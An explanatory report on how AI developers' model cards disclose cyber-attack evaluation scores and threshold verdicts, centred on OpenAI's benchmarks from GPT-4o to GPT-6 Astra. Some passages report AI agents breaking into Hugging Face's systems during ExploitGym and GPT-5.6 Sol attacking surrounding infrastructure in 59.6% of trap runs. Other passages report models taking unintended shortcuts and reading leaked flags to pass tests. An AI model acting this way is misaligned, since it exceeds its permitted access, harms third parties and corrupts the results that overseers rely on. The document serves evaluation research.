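# From numeric cyber scores to threshold verdicts in AI model cards

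## What model cards report about hacking ability

A model card, or system card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The largest developers' cards include a cybersecurity section on how well the model can hack. Some cards give a score for every test. Others give one combined figure, leave results out, or state only whether the model has reached a level of ability that the developer defined in advance as dangerous. These differences affect how well people outside the company can track the growth of AI hacking ability, because much of the evidence appears nowhere else.

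Model cards began with a concern about fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They wanted results broken down by group and condition, because a face-analysis system can have a good average score and still fail badly on darker-skinned women. They expected readers to include engineers, companies choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions.

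Today's cards are far longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released that September, has more than fifty figures and a change log. Within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores, revised the section on the model's alignment and added appendices on other products. As in the 2018 proposal, developers write the cards for their own products and decide what to include.

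Outsiders rely on model cards because they mostly can't repeat the tests. Some test sets are private, and developers often measure hacking ability on an unreleased version of the model with safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that a security flaw is real), so a researcher with an ordinary account would mostly be measuring refusals. A few outside testers get special access, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular.

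### A task from start to finish

Most cyber scores count solved tasks. The classic task is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, in which human hackers also compete. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite CTF contests, and it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of human competitors.

In a typical task, testers build an isolated environment around a program with a security flaw and hide a short secret string, called the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. The model receives an instruction, a command line, some standard hacking tools and perhaps the program's source code. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, often many times over. If the target is a small web shop, for example, the model might look through the pages, find that the search box passes text to the database unchecked, use that flaw to extract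 an administrator's password, log in and open the file that holds the flag. The model then submits the string, and a script marks the task as solved if it matches the flag and failed otherwise, even if the model ran out of time one step short.

Some test sets check more than whether the model submitted the correct flag. ExploitGym, a public set of 869 challenges, generates its flags dynamically so that a model can't recite one from memory. A second AI system then judges whether the model got in through the intended flaw or found a shortcut, and partial progress earns no credit.

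### The main kinds of test

A CTF set is a collection of such tasks, usually covering topics like web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). CTFs are easy to grade, but they differ from real attacks, as *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A CTF gives the model a specific objective, while a real attacker works in much more ambiguous conditions. The model may also have seen published solutions to old challenges during training.

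Known-vulnerability tests use flaws in real software that someone has already found and fixed. ExploitBench has 41 of them, all from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed version and the fix and has to build a working attack, with credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of past flaws inflated the result, because in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled from the historical record. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update published two days before the release, describes a replacement set of 20 newer flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0%. This score appears to count only complete break-ins, so the drop probably overstates how much memory helped.

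In a simulated network, or cyber range, the model has to break into one machine, move to others and reach a goal deep inside the network. These tests are more realistic than a single puzzle but still easier than a real intrusion. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on one of AISI's ranges, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had a foothold. It cautioned that its ranges lack security features found in real networks.

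In expert-led trials, specialists run a model on real software and check what it finds. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser, with a rule against offering it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some production protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Such a trial can provide strong evidence that a model can do something, but it covers too few runs to show reliably how often the model would succeed. A related design, the controlled trial, compares people working with and without the model's help.

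All the scored tests can saturate, which means that models solve nearly every task and the test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. AISI reached this point with two 2026 models, which succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. OpenAI dropped its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, a known-vulnerability test, for the same reason, which ended its series of scores on both.

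### What moves a percentage

The simplest cyber score is the fraction of tasks the model solves. Several choices by the tester can change this score even when the model stays the same.

The number of attempts is the easiest to work out. A score written pass@1 gives the model one try per task, while pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here is an invented set of four tasks:

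| Task | Chance per try | Chance of at least one success in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 94% |
| C | 10% | 34% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| Expected score | 40% (pass@1) | 57% (pass@4) |

Real models also solve more tasks when given more attempts. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It solved far fewer, so its failures must be concentrated on tasks it almost never solves.

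Irregular's results in the Astra card show how much the choice of figure can matter. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, which a developer could report as 90%, but its average success rate over all attempts was 59%.

Results also depend on scaffolding, the software testers add to let a model run commands, keep notes or start helper agents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers have no standard for scaffolding, which makes their results hard to compare. For ExploitGym, OpenAI kept the environment offline and blocked the installation of new software. In the browser trial, Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents.

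A model's score also depends on the token budget, the amount of text it may read and write before the tester stops it. (A token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word.) In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, AISI warns that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. In AISI's own suite, models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million.

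Developers sometimes run only part of a test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in late 2025, and the clearest examples in its comparison come from outside cybersecurity. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Google left two tests out of an AI-research benchmark because they needed internet access. A model that solved 358 of the 477 coding tasks and would have failed the other 23 would score 75% on the subset and 72% on the full set.

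Refusals can have a larger effect, because a model that declines a task for safety reasons fails it, however capable it is. On a biology test in the Astra card, the model scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, also lower scores if the tester leaves them on. The cyber results in *Path to Astra* come from a special access tier, and OpenAI notes that they do not describe the default product.

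### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Developers define their thresholds in safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it poses an unprecedented threat, for instance because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

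Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It has one for cybersecurity, cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold gives early warning.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. The Frontier Model Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic as of January 2026, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute found that no safety level in the policy had a formal cyber threshold. Both can be right if Anthropic watches for this ability but hasn't tied it to a particular level.

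A statement that a model has, has not or may have reached a threshold is a threshold verdict.

### Four forms of disclosure

What a developer publishes about a cyber test takes one of four forms. The examples are invented.

| Form | What the reader gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A separate score for each test or difficulty level | "Easy tasks 92%, medium 61%, hard 18%, one attempt each." |
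| Aggregated score or chart | One figure for tasks of different kinds, or a plot without exact values | "The model solved 64% of our cyber tasks." |
| Redacted result | Word that a test took place, with the result or key details removed | "We tested the model on industrial control software and are withholding the outcome." |
| Bare verdict | A threshold verdict without the scores behind it | "The model does not reach our cyber threshold." |

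One model card can report results in several forms, and a verdict printed next to its scores differs from a verdict given alone. For a test called Sandbox Bench, the Astra card breaks the result down by type of target: four of five runtimes, five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies. It plots the ExploitGym results in a chart without giving a percentage in the text, though the launch announcement gives one (42.4%). OpenAI withholds the name of the browser that Astra broke into, to protect systems that may still be unpatched. The card also gives a verdict, Critical. OpenAI's framework permits all of this, since it commits the company to publishing capability results for major releases but allows it to redact or summarize them to protect safety or intellectual property.

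### Scores and verdicts

A verdict is a judgment about a model's danger in the world. No single test can settle it, because a score records only how the model did on that test under particular settings. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing verdicts on several evaluations, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Its members also haven't agreed on what words like "significant" mean in their own thresholds.

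OpenAI starts with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results, can ask for deeper study, and recommends a decision to the company's leadership. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment" in its framework. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

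Rating Astra required judgment. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and no formula combines those two findings. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. After more testing, it decided that Astra had reached that level.

Scores and verdicts can therefore change independently. A developer could publish a score of 40% for one model and 75% for the next, and correctly place both below its threshold. A reader who saw only the verdicts would miss the increase. The scores alone would also be insufficient, because solving 75% of a set of puzzles doesn't show whether a person with little training could now use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

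## OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5: three difficulty levels become one score

From 2024 to spring 2026, OpenAI tested its main models on capture-the-flag tasks and published the results in some form. Its early cards gave three percentages per model, one each for high-school, collegiate and professional tasks. By November 2025 it reported only the professional score. In February 2026 OpenAI began treating its leading models as High in cybersecurity, although it wasn't certain that they had reached that level. The scores rose over time partly because OpenAI changed the tasks, the number of attempts and the conditions the models worked under.

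### Three percentages per model

In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 tasks, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began sensibly, but then stuck with a strategy that had failed, or printed files so large that they filled its context window (the limited text it can work with at once).

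OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) used a different test, with "over a hundred" tasks. o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 12 attempts at each task and up to 60 rounds of tool use. It solved 46%, 13% and 13% of tasks at the three difficulty levels. Some of the gain over GPT-4o probably comes from the more generous limits. OpenAI also restated the scores of o1-preview, an earlier version, after updating its method. o1-preview scored higher than o1 at every level (50%, 25% and 16%). OpenAI thought this was mostly because o1-preview followed instructions better. Both models got a cyber rating of Low, the lowest of the four ratings then in use.

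OpenAI gave its first Medium cyber rating to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to the *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, the agent without web access solved 82%, 55% and 47% of tasks at the three difficulty levels. Starting with its tests of o3-mini that January, OpenAI had repaired faulty tasks, under 10% of the set, and it warned that the older scores for o1 and GPT-4o might therefore be too low. OpenAI described deep research as scoring "nearly 3x higher" than o1 on collegiate tasks, but 55% is more than four times the 13% in o1's card.

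With web access, deep research did much better, solving 92%, 91% and 70% of tasks at the three difficulty levels. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found many in which the model had read crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a published solution. Without those attempts, the success rate per try on professional tasks fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the advantage over the offline version was within the margin of error. For later models, OpenAI tried to keep such lookups out of the CTF results. Allowing 12 tries also raised the scores considerably. Before OpenAI removed any attempts, the model with browsing solved 70% of professional tasks within 12 tries, but only 29.6% of single tries succeeded.

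OpenAI's scoring rule is slightly ambiguous. The company runs each task 16 times and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). Pass@12 is usually estimated as the chance that a random 12 of the 16 attempts include a success, so a task solved once counts as 75% solved and a task solved twice as 95%. If OpenAI instead picks the 12 most favorable attempts, a single success counts in full and the score is a pass@16. The choice of method makes little difference within OpenAI's series if the company always made the same one, but it could matter in a comparison with another developer.

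OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* came out in the same month as the deep research card and has much lower scores of 53%, 16% and 2%, with a rating of Low. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model but not a reasoning model. The professional scores drop from 47% to 2% when listed by date, which reflects the kind of model more than the pace of progress.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports the highest scores that models without web access achieved on the old task set. The larger model, o3, solved 89%, 68% and 59% of tasks at the three difficulty levels, and o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. OpenAI attributed these scores to better tool use and the models' ability to make good use of long attempts. It concluded that neither model reached the High threshold.

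That verdict was less specific than the one for deep research because o3 was the first release under a revised Preparedness Framework, which dropped the Low and Medium ratings. Deep research had solved 47% of the professional tasks and was rated Medium. Two months later, o3 solved 59% and was rated only "not High", as was every OpenAI model until the following February. The verdicts therefore stopped showing progress below High while scores were rising fastest.

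### New tasks, then fewer levels

OpenAI replaced the task set in July 2025 for the release of ChatGPT agent, a model that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The new set had more recent challenges and a better balance across difficulty levels, and left out tasks that were trivial or measured little. OpenAI warned that scores weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set. It also re-ran o3 and o4-mini on the new tasks, so those two models have scores on both sets.

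After changing the task set, OpenAI removed the difficulty levels one at a time. In August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models that anyone can download, left out the high-school results because those tasks had become too easy to provide any information about risk. In November, four months after the task set changed, OpenAI also dropped the collegiate results with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding jobs.

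The remaining score is the professional score, which OpenAI had published since GPT-4o, not an average of the old three. Dropping the easy levels removed little information about the strongest models, which solved nearly all the tasks at those levels. The July change of tasks disrupted the series more, because it also made earlier and later professional scores incomparable.

OpenAI's professional CTF score for o3 was 59% in April 2025, and it later gave a CTF score of 27% for GPT-5, released that August. The drop reflects the change in tasks rather than a loss of hacking ability. XBOW (2025), a company that works on automated hacking, quoted the GPT-5 card's statement that the model "performs comparably to OpenAI o3" on CTFs, and noted that OpenAI's chart put it slightly below. If "30–50% lower" means a proportional drop, o3's 59% would become 30–41% on the new tasks. If it means percentage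 points, the range would be 9–29%. Under either reading, GPT-5's 27% roughly fits a model slightly weaker than o3.

XBOW called OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5's offensive ability conservative. GPT-5 also beat most human competitors in the contests that Reworr and colleagues entered. OpenAI's assessment and the contest result can both be right, since a contestant can rank very high in a hard contest while leaving many tasks unsolved.

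OpenAI also changed how it publishes the scores. Up to o3, it gave them in the text of the card. From ChatGPT agent on, the text mostly compares models in words ("slightly higher", "the strongest performing model"), and the values are in a chart. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on, OpenAI stopped stating how many tasks the set contains, so a reader can't tell whether a gain of five points means one more task or ten. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the exact score of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the flagship of March 2026, only in an appendix that OpenAI added 12 days later for a smaller model.

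The table covers the main models. Where it has no CTF percentage, it gives OpenAI's comparison with another model. The last row relies on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-5.5 with the faster GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Model and date | CTF tasks | Attempts | CTF score (high school / collegiate / professional) | CVE-Bench | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 172 | 10 | 19% / 0% / 1% | – | Low |
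| o1, December 2024 | Over 100 | 12 | 46% / 13% / 13% | – | Low |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Over 100, a few repaired | 12 | Below deep research at the two higher levels | – | Low |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Over 100 | 12 | 82% / 55% / 47% (offline) | – | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Over 100 | 12 | 53% / 16% / 2% | – | Low |
| o3, April 2025 | Over 100 | 12 | 89% / 68% / 59% | – | Not High |
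| GPT-5, August 2025 | New, harder set | 12 | 27% (one figure, stated later) | – | Not High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Professional only, number not stated | 12 | 76% | 80% | Not High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Same | 12 | Chart only | About 69% | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Same | 12 | Close to GPT-5.4 Thinking | 90% | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Same | 12 | 88.23% | 86.27% | Treated as High |
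| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Same | 12 | Above GPT-5.4 Thinking | Above GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High |

### From 27% to 76% in three months

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a post about safeguards, that CTF performance had improved from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

Both figures probably come from the same tasks. The 76% is the professional score from the Codex-Max card. In that card OpenAI listed that year's changes to its cyber tests, and it last changed the CTF tasks in July, before GPT-5. The scoring rule also stayed the same, with 16 runs and pass@12. The post doesn't name the difficulty level behind the 27%. It is most likely the professional level too, and if the figure included easier tasks, the like-for-like rise would be larger.

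But the conditions were different. When Codex-Max's context window fills up, it can condense its work so far and carry on in a fresh window, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows and named this as a main reason for the better cyber results. Earlier models tended to lose coherence when the window filled, so some of the 49 points come from lifting a limit on how long the model could work.

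The 76% is still a fair description of the product, since anyone who uses Codex-Max gets compaction too, and a real attacker would certainly use it. But because compaction may have raised the score, the result doesn't establish that the model had become almost three times as skilled at hacking since August. To test that, OpenAI would need to run Codex-Max with a single context window, or GPT-5 with an equivalent memory aid, and the card describes neither run.

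Irregular tested Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found its hacking ability similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. Codex-Max solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and 1 hard. These are small numbers on different tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with a tripling of skill.

Compaction can't explain the whole rise. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialized for coding that came out between the two models, scored 50% on the same professional tasks, so about half of the rise came before compaction. The statement therefore compares a general model with a coding model that could also work longer. The improvement was real, but the two figures don't show how much of it came from skill, specialization or working time.

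### CVE-Bench and the cyber range

OpenAI added CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, in the Codex-Max card. The model gets a general description of its goal, but not the application's source code or a description of the flaw, and has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the other six to its own systems. It scored the test by pass@1 to measure how consistently a model succeeds, because an attacker who fails often is easier to notice.

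Codex-Max scored 80%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general reasoning model released the following month, scored 11 points lower, and OpenAI noted that Codex-Max could work across several context windows. GPT-5.2-Codex then scored 87%, according to VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth*, and the benchmark tracker Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90%. In these later cards OpenAI ran each challenge three times, for a total of 102 runs, so one run is worth about one percentage point. The scores of GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking are all within four runs of each other, so by early 2026 the test could barely separate OpenAI's best models.

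OpenAI introduced the cyber range, a simulated network, with o3. It had two scenarios, and in the harder one the model had to break into the network of a small online shop and steal data from its cloud storage. OpenAI ran each scenario with no help, with hints, and with part of the solution code. Both o3 and o4-mini succeeded only when given the code. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on five scenarios. According to XBOW's quotation from the GPT-5 model card, the model solved none of them without help.

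In November 2025, OpenAI replaced the three levels of help with a pass or fail for each scenario. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, which is a low bar. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would pass 81%. A chance result in one scenario can move the combined pass rate by seven to nine percentage points, depending on how many scenarios the card includes.

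The number of scenarios kept changing, and OpenAI restated the rates of older models each time. The addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex has 11 scenarios, of which Codex-Max passed nine, or 81.8%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI increased the number to 15, and OwnYourAI's summary of that card lists Codex-Max at 60%, or nine out of 15. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI printed a dash instead of a result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four scenarios, but the model's combined rate of 47% is seven out of 15, so the dashes count as failures. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI removed two scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking had both passed, and their rates fell again.

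Readers can recover most of the detail lost in the single score because OpenAI published a result for each scenario. Nine scenarios appear in every cyber range table from the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum to the GPT-5.5 Instant card.

| Model | Combined pass rate, as published | Passes on the nine shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8%, later 60% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 63.6%, later 47% | 5 |
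| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7%, later 53.3% | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80%, later 76.9% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.3%, later 69.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 9 |

On the nine shared scenarios, GPT-5.5 passes two more than Codex-Max, and the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking disappears. Even these scenarios weren't entirely stable, since OpenAI repaired two of them after the Codex-Max release. In one of the two, Leaked Token, Codex-Max had exploited a misconfiguration that the designers hadn't intended, and OpenAI scored this as "partial". When GPT-5.2-Codex later solved it by another unintended route, OpenAI scored it as a pass.

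### What "treated as High" means

In its December 2025 post, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. In the GPT-5.2 card that same month, OpenAI wrote that those models had no "plausible chance" of reaching it. The two statements are consistent because the post describes how the company prepared and the card describes what it concluded. But within about two months, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

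The three tests can rule High out but can't establish it. From Codex-Max on, OpenAI describes excelling on all of them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It ties each test to a skill it found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. A model that does badly on one test lacks one of those skills and isn't High. Even if it does well on all three, it might fail against a real target with defenders watching, which none of the tests include.

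Before February 2026, OpenAI had always found that its models fell short of High in some way. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could solve a cyber range scenario unaided. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best CTF result yet, but OpenAI judged that it wasn't consistent enough for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests, according to OwnYourAI's summary.

OpenAI explained its reasoning a month later, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model met each of the "canary thresholds", test results that serve as a warning, so OpenAI could not rule out that its cyber capability was High. The company also wrote that it couldn't be certain the model had this capability. The verdict for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore means that OpenAI's tests could no longer show that the models were safe enough to go without High safeguards. For users, the effect was much the same as if the models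 had reached the threshold. OpenAI added monitoring of cyber requests and limited the riskier uses to vetted security professionals.

Irregular's results for GPT-5.4 Thinking fit this uncertainty. The model solved five of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved one. But GPT-5.4 Thinking's average success rate was only 11%, and OpenAI had earlier written that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with High. By that standard, the 11% rate is evidence against the model having reached High, at least for long operations.

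Precautionary verdicts can turn out to be too strict. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology since August 2025, also without definitive evidence. Then a randomized trial tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work on viruses. In the trial, 5.2% of participants with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In March 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not been High in biology. The GPT-5.4 card describes no comparable trial for hacking, so readers can't tell whether the cyber verdicts were also too strict.

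Readers also can't work out the canary thresholds from the published scores. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI judged to be below its threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower, at 86.27%, but met every threshold. A fixed pass mark on the published scores can't produce both verdicts. OpenAI may have lowered the mark or re-run the older model, or it may measure consistency by something other than the average. The text of the GPT-5.4 card doesn't give a value for any of the three thresholds.

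For GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the CTF set, CVE-Bench and the range, and added a test called VulnLM. GPT-5.5 failed only one of the 13 range scenarios, in which the model has to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. The old tests could therefore measure almost no further improvement, and OpenAI soon retired two of them.

### Smaller models and short documents

OpenAI did not always report more detailed cyber results for flagship models than for minor ones. GPT-5.2-Codex got only OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), but the addendum's cyber section is fuller than the main card's. It adds two range scenarios and a set of long scenarios run by Irregular, none of which the model solved.

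The main GPT-5.2 card gives all the GPT-5.2 models a verdict of "not High" but reports cyber results only for the Thinking version. The verdict is easy to believe for the other versions if they are weaker than the model OpenAI tested.

In the appendix to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI judged GPT-5.4 mini below High in cybersecurity and published two scores, 81.32% on the CTF tasks and 83.33% on CVE-Bench. Both are within about seven points of the scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI treated as High, and both are above those for Codex-Max. OpenAI explained over several paragraphs why the mini model was below High in biology, but for cybersecurity it gave no explanation and no cyber range result. The small model probably fell short on the range, since the range tests long operations, but the appendix doesn't include evidence to confirm this.

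GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday use, got a complete cyber section in May 2026. OpenAI tested it at the highest reasoning effort, although users would get it at low effort. It beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on the CTF tasks and CVE-Bench and passed 10 of 13 range scenarios. OpenAI treated it as High even though it was much weaker than GPT-5.5 on long tasks. For a different risk category, the same card gives a verdict without test results. OpenAI didn't run its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, and declared the model below High because it was less capable than GPT-5.5.

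## OpenAI from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2: a Critical verdict and new tests

By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring close to the maximum on OpenAI's older cyber tests. OpenAI then moved to a new set of tests, and in September it gave a model its highest cyber rating, Critical, for the first time. The card for that model, GPT-6 Astra, has results from six scored tests, two expert-led trials and three test suites run by Irregular. But readers can compare few of these results with earlier ones, and OpenAI published the least detail about the trials that probably mattered most for the verdict.

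### From High to Critical in eight weeks

In July 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, made up of Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest). In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in a preview of the card why they fell short of Critical. Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of an exploit, but in testing they couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on their own. (A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to use.)

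A month later OpenAI was less sure about its next model. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits "of all severity levels".
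- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker statement than "meets", but OpenAI acted on it immediately. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet satisfy stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. The notice contains no test scores, so for more than three weeks the public had only a tentative verdict.

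During those weeks OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 for security work. OpenAI rated this version High but not Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with its card and published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which gives the verdict in plain words and links to the full results but includes no cyber scores.

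### What OpenAI dropped

In the Astra card, OpenAI retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. It also retired VulnLMP, a test from earlier cards, in favor of the new tests and the expert-led trials. The card's cyber section has no cyber range results. OpenAI doesn't list the range among the retired tests, so the company may have dropped it earlier.

OpenAI gave no final CTF or CVE-Bench score for Astra. In the biology section of the same card, it reported results from two retired tests one last time, partly to explain what was wrong with them. A last cyber score would probably have been near the maximum, so readers would have learned little from it about how good Astra was. But it would have placed the model on the same scale as its predecessors.

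### Six new tests

Four of the new tests are public (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench), and OpenAI built the other two. It had already used ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro for GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks without an example attack to copy. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, which range from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice. The model gets five attempts per flaw, and OpenAI pools the signs from all five. If they show eight of the 16 signs between them, the model scores 50% on that flaw. If any one attempt ends with the model running its own commands, it scores 100%. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

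Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Because of the pooling, one success in five attempts on each flaw would have been enough for that score. This is a sensible rule for judging what an attacker could do with the model, since attackers can usually try again, but it doesn't measure how reliably Astra succeeds.

OpenAI's replacement set, the Internal Port, consists of 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 31.5% on the set. During the test, it also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

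ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Its 869 challenges consist of 502 flaws in ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that takes control of a remote target. OpenAI capped the tokens the model could use but not the time.

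OpenAI chose an offline setting for ExploitGym after an incident in which AI agents working on it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a trap from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cyber safeguards, tried this in 59.6% of cases and solved 0.3% legitimately. Astra never tried it and solved 1.3%. The rule that only the intended flaw counts therefore matters a great deal for scores on this test.

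In SEC-Bench Pro, the model has to find the flaw itself. The version OpenAI used has 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The model submits an input that should trigger the flaw, and the grader runs it on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. The grader also checks that the problem comes from the part of the code the test targets.

In SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, a model gets credit for a compiled program only if it meets all six objectives. Astra solved 260 of the 262 tasks (99.2%) within four attempts, against 180 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. The underlying programs were written privately, so a model shouldn't have seen them in training. However, all 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. A model that works out one program probably finds its other versions easier, so Astra's 80-task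 lead is weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

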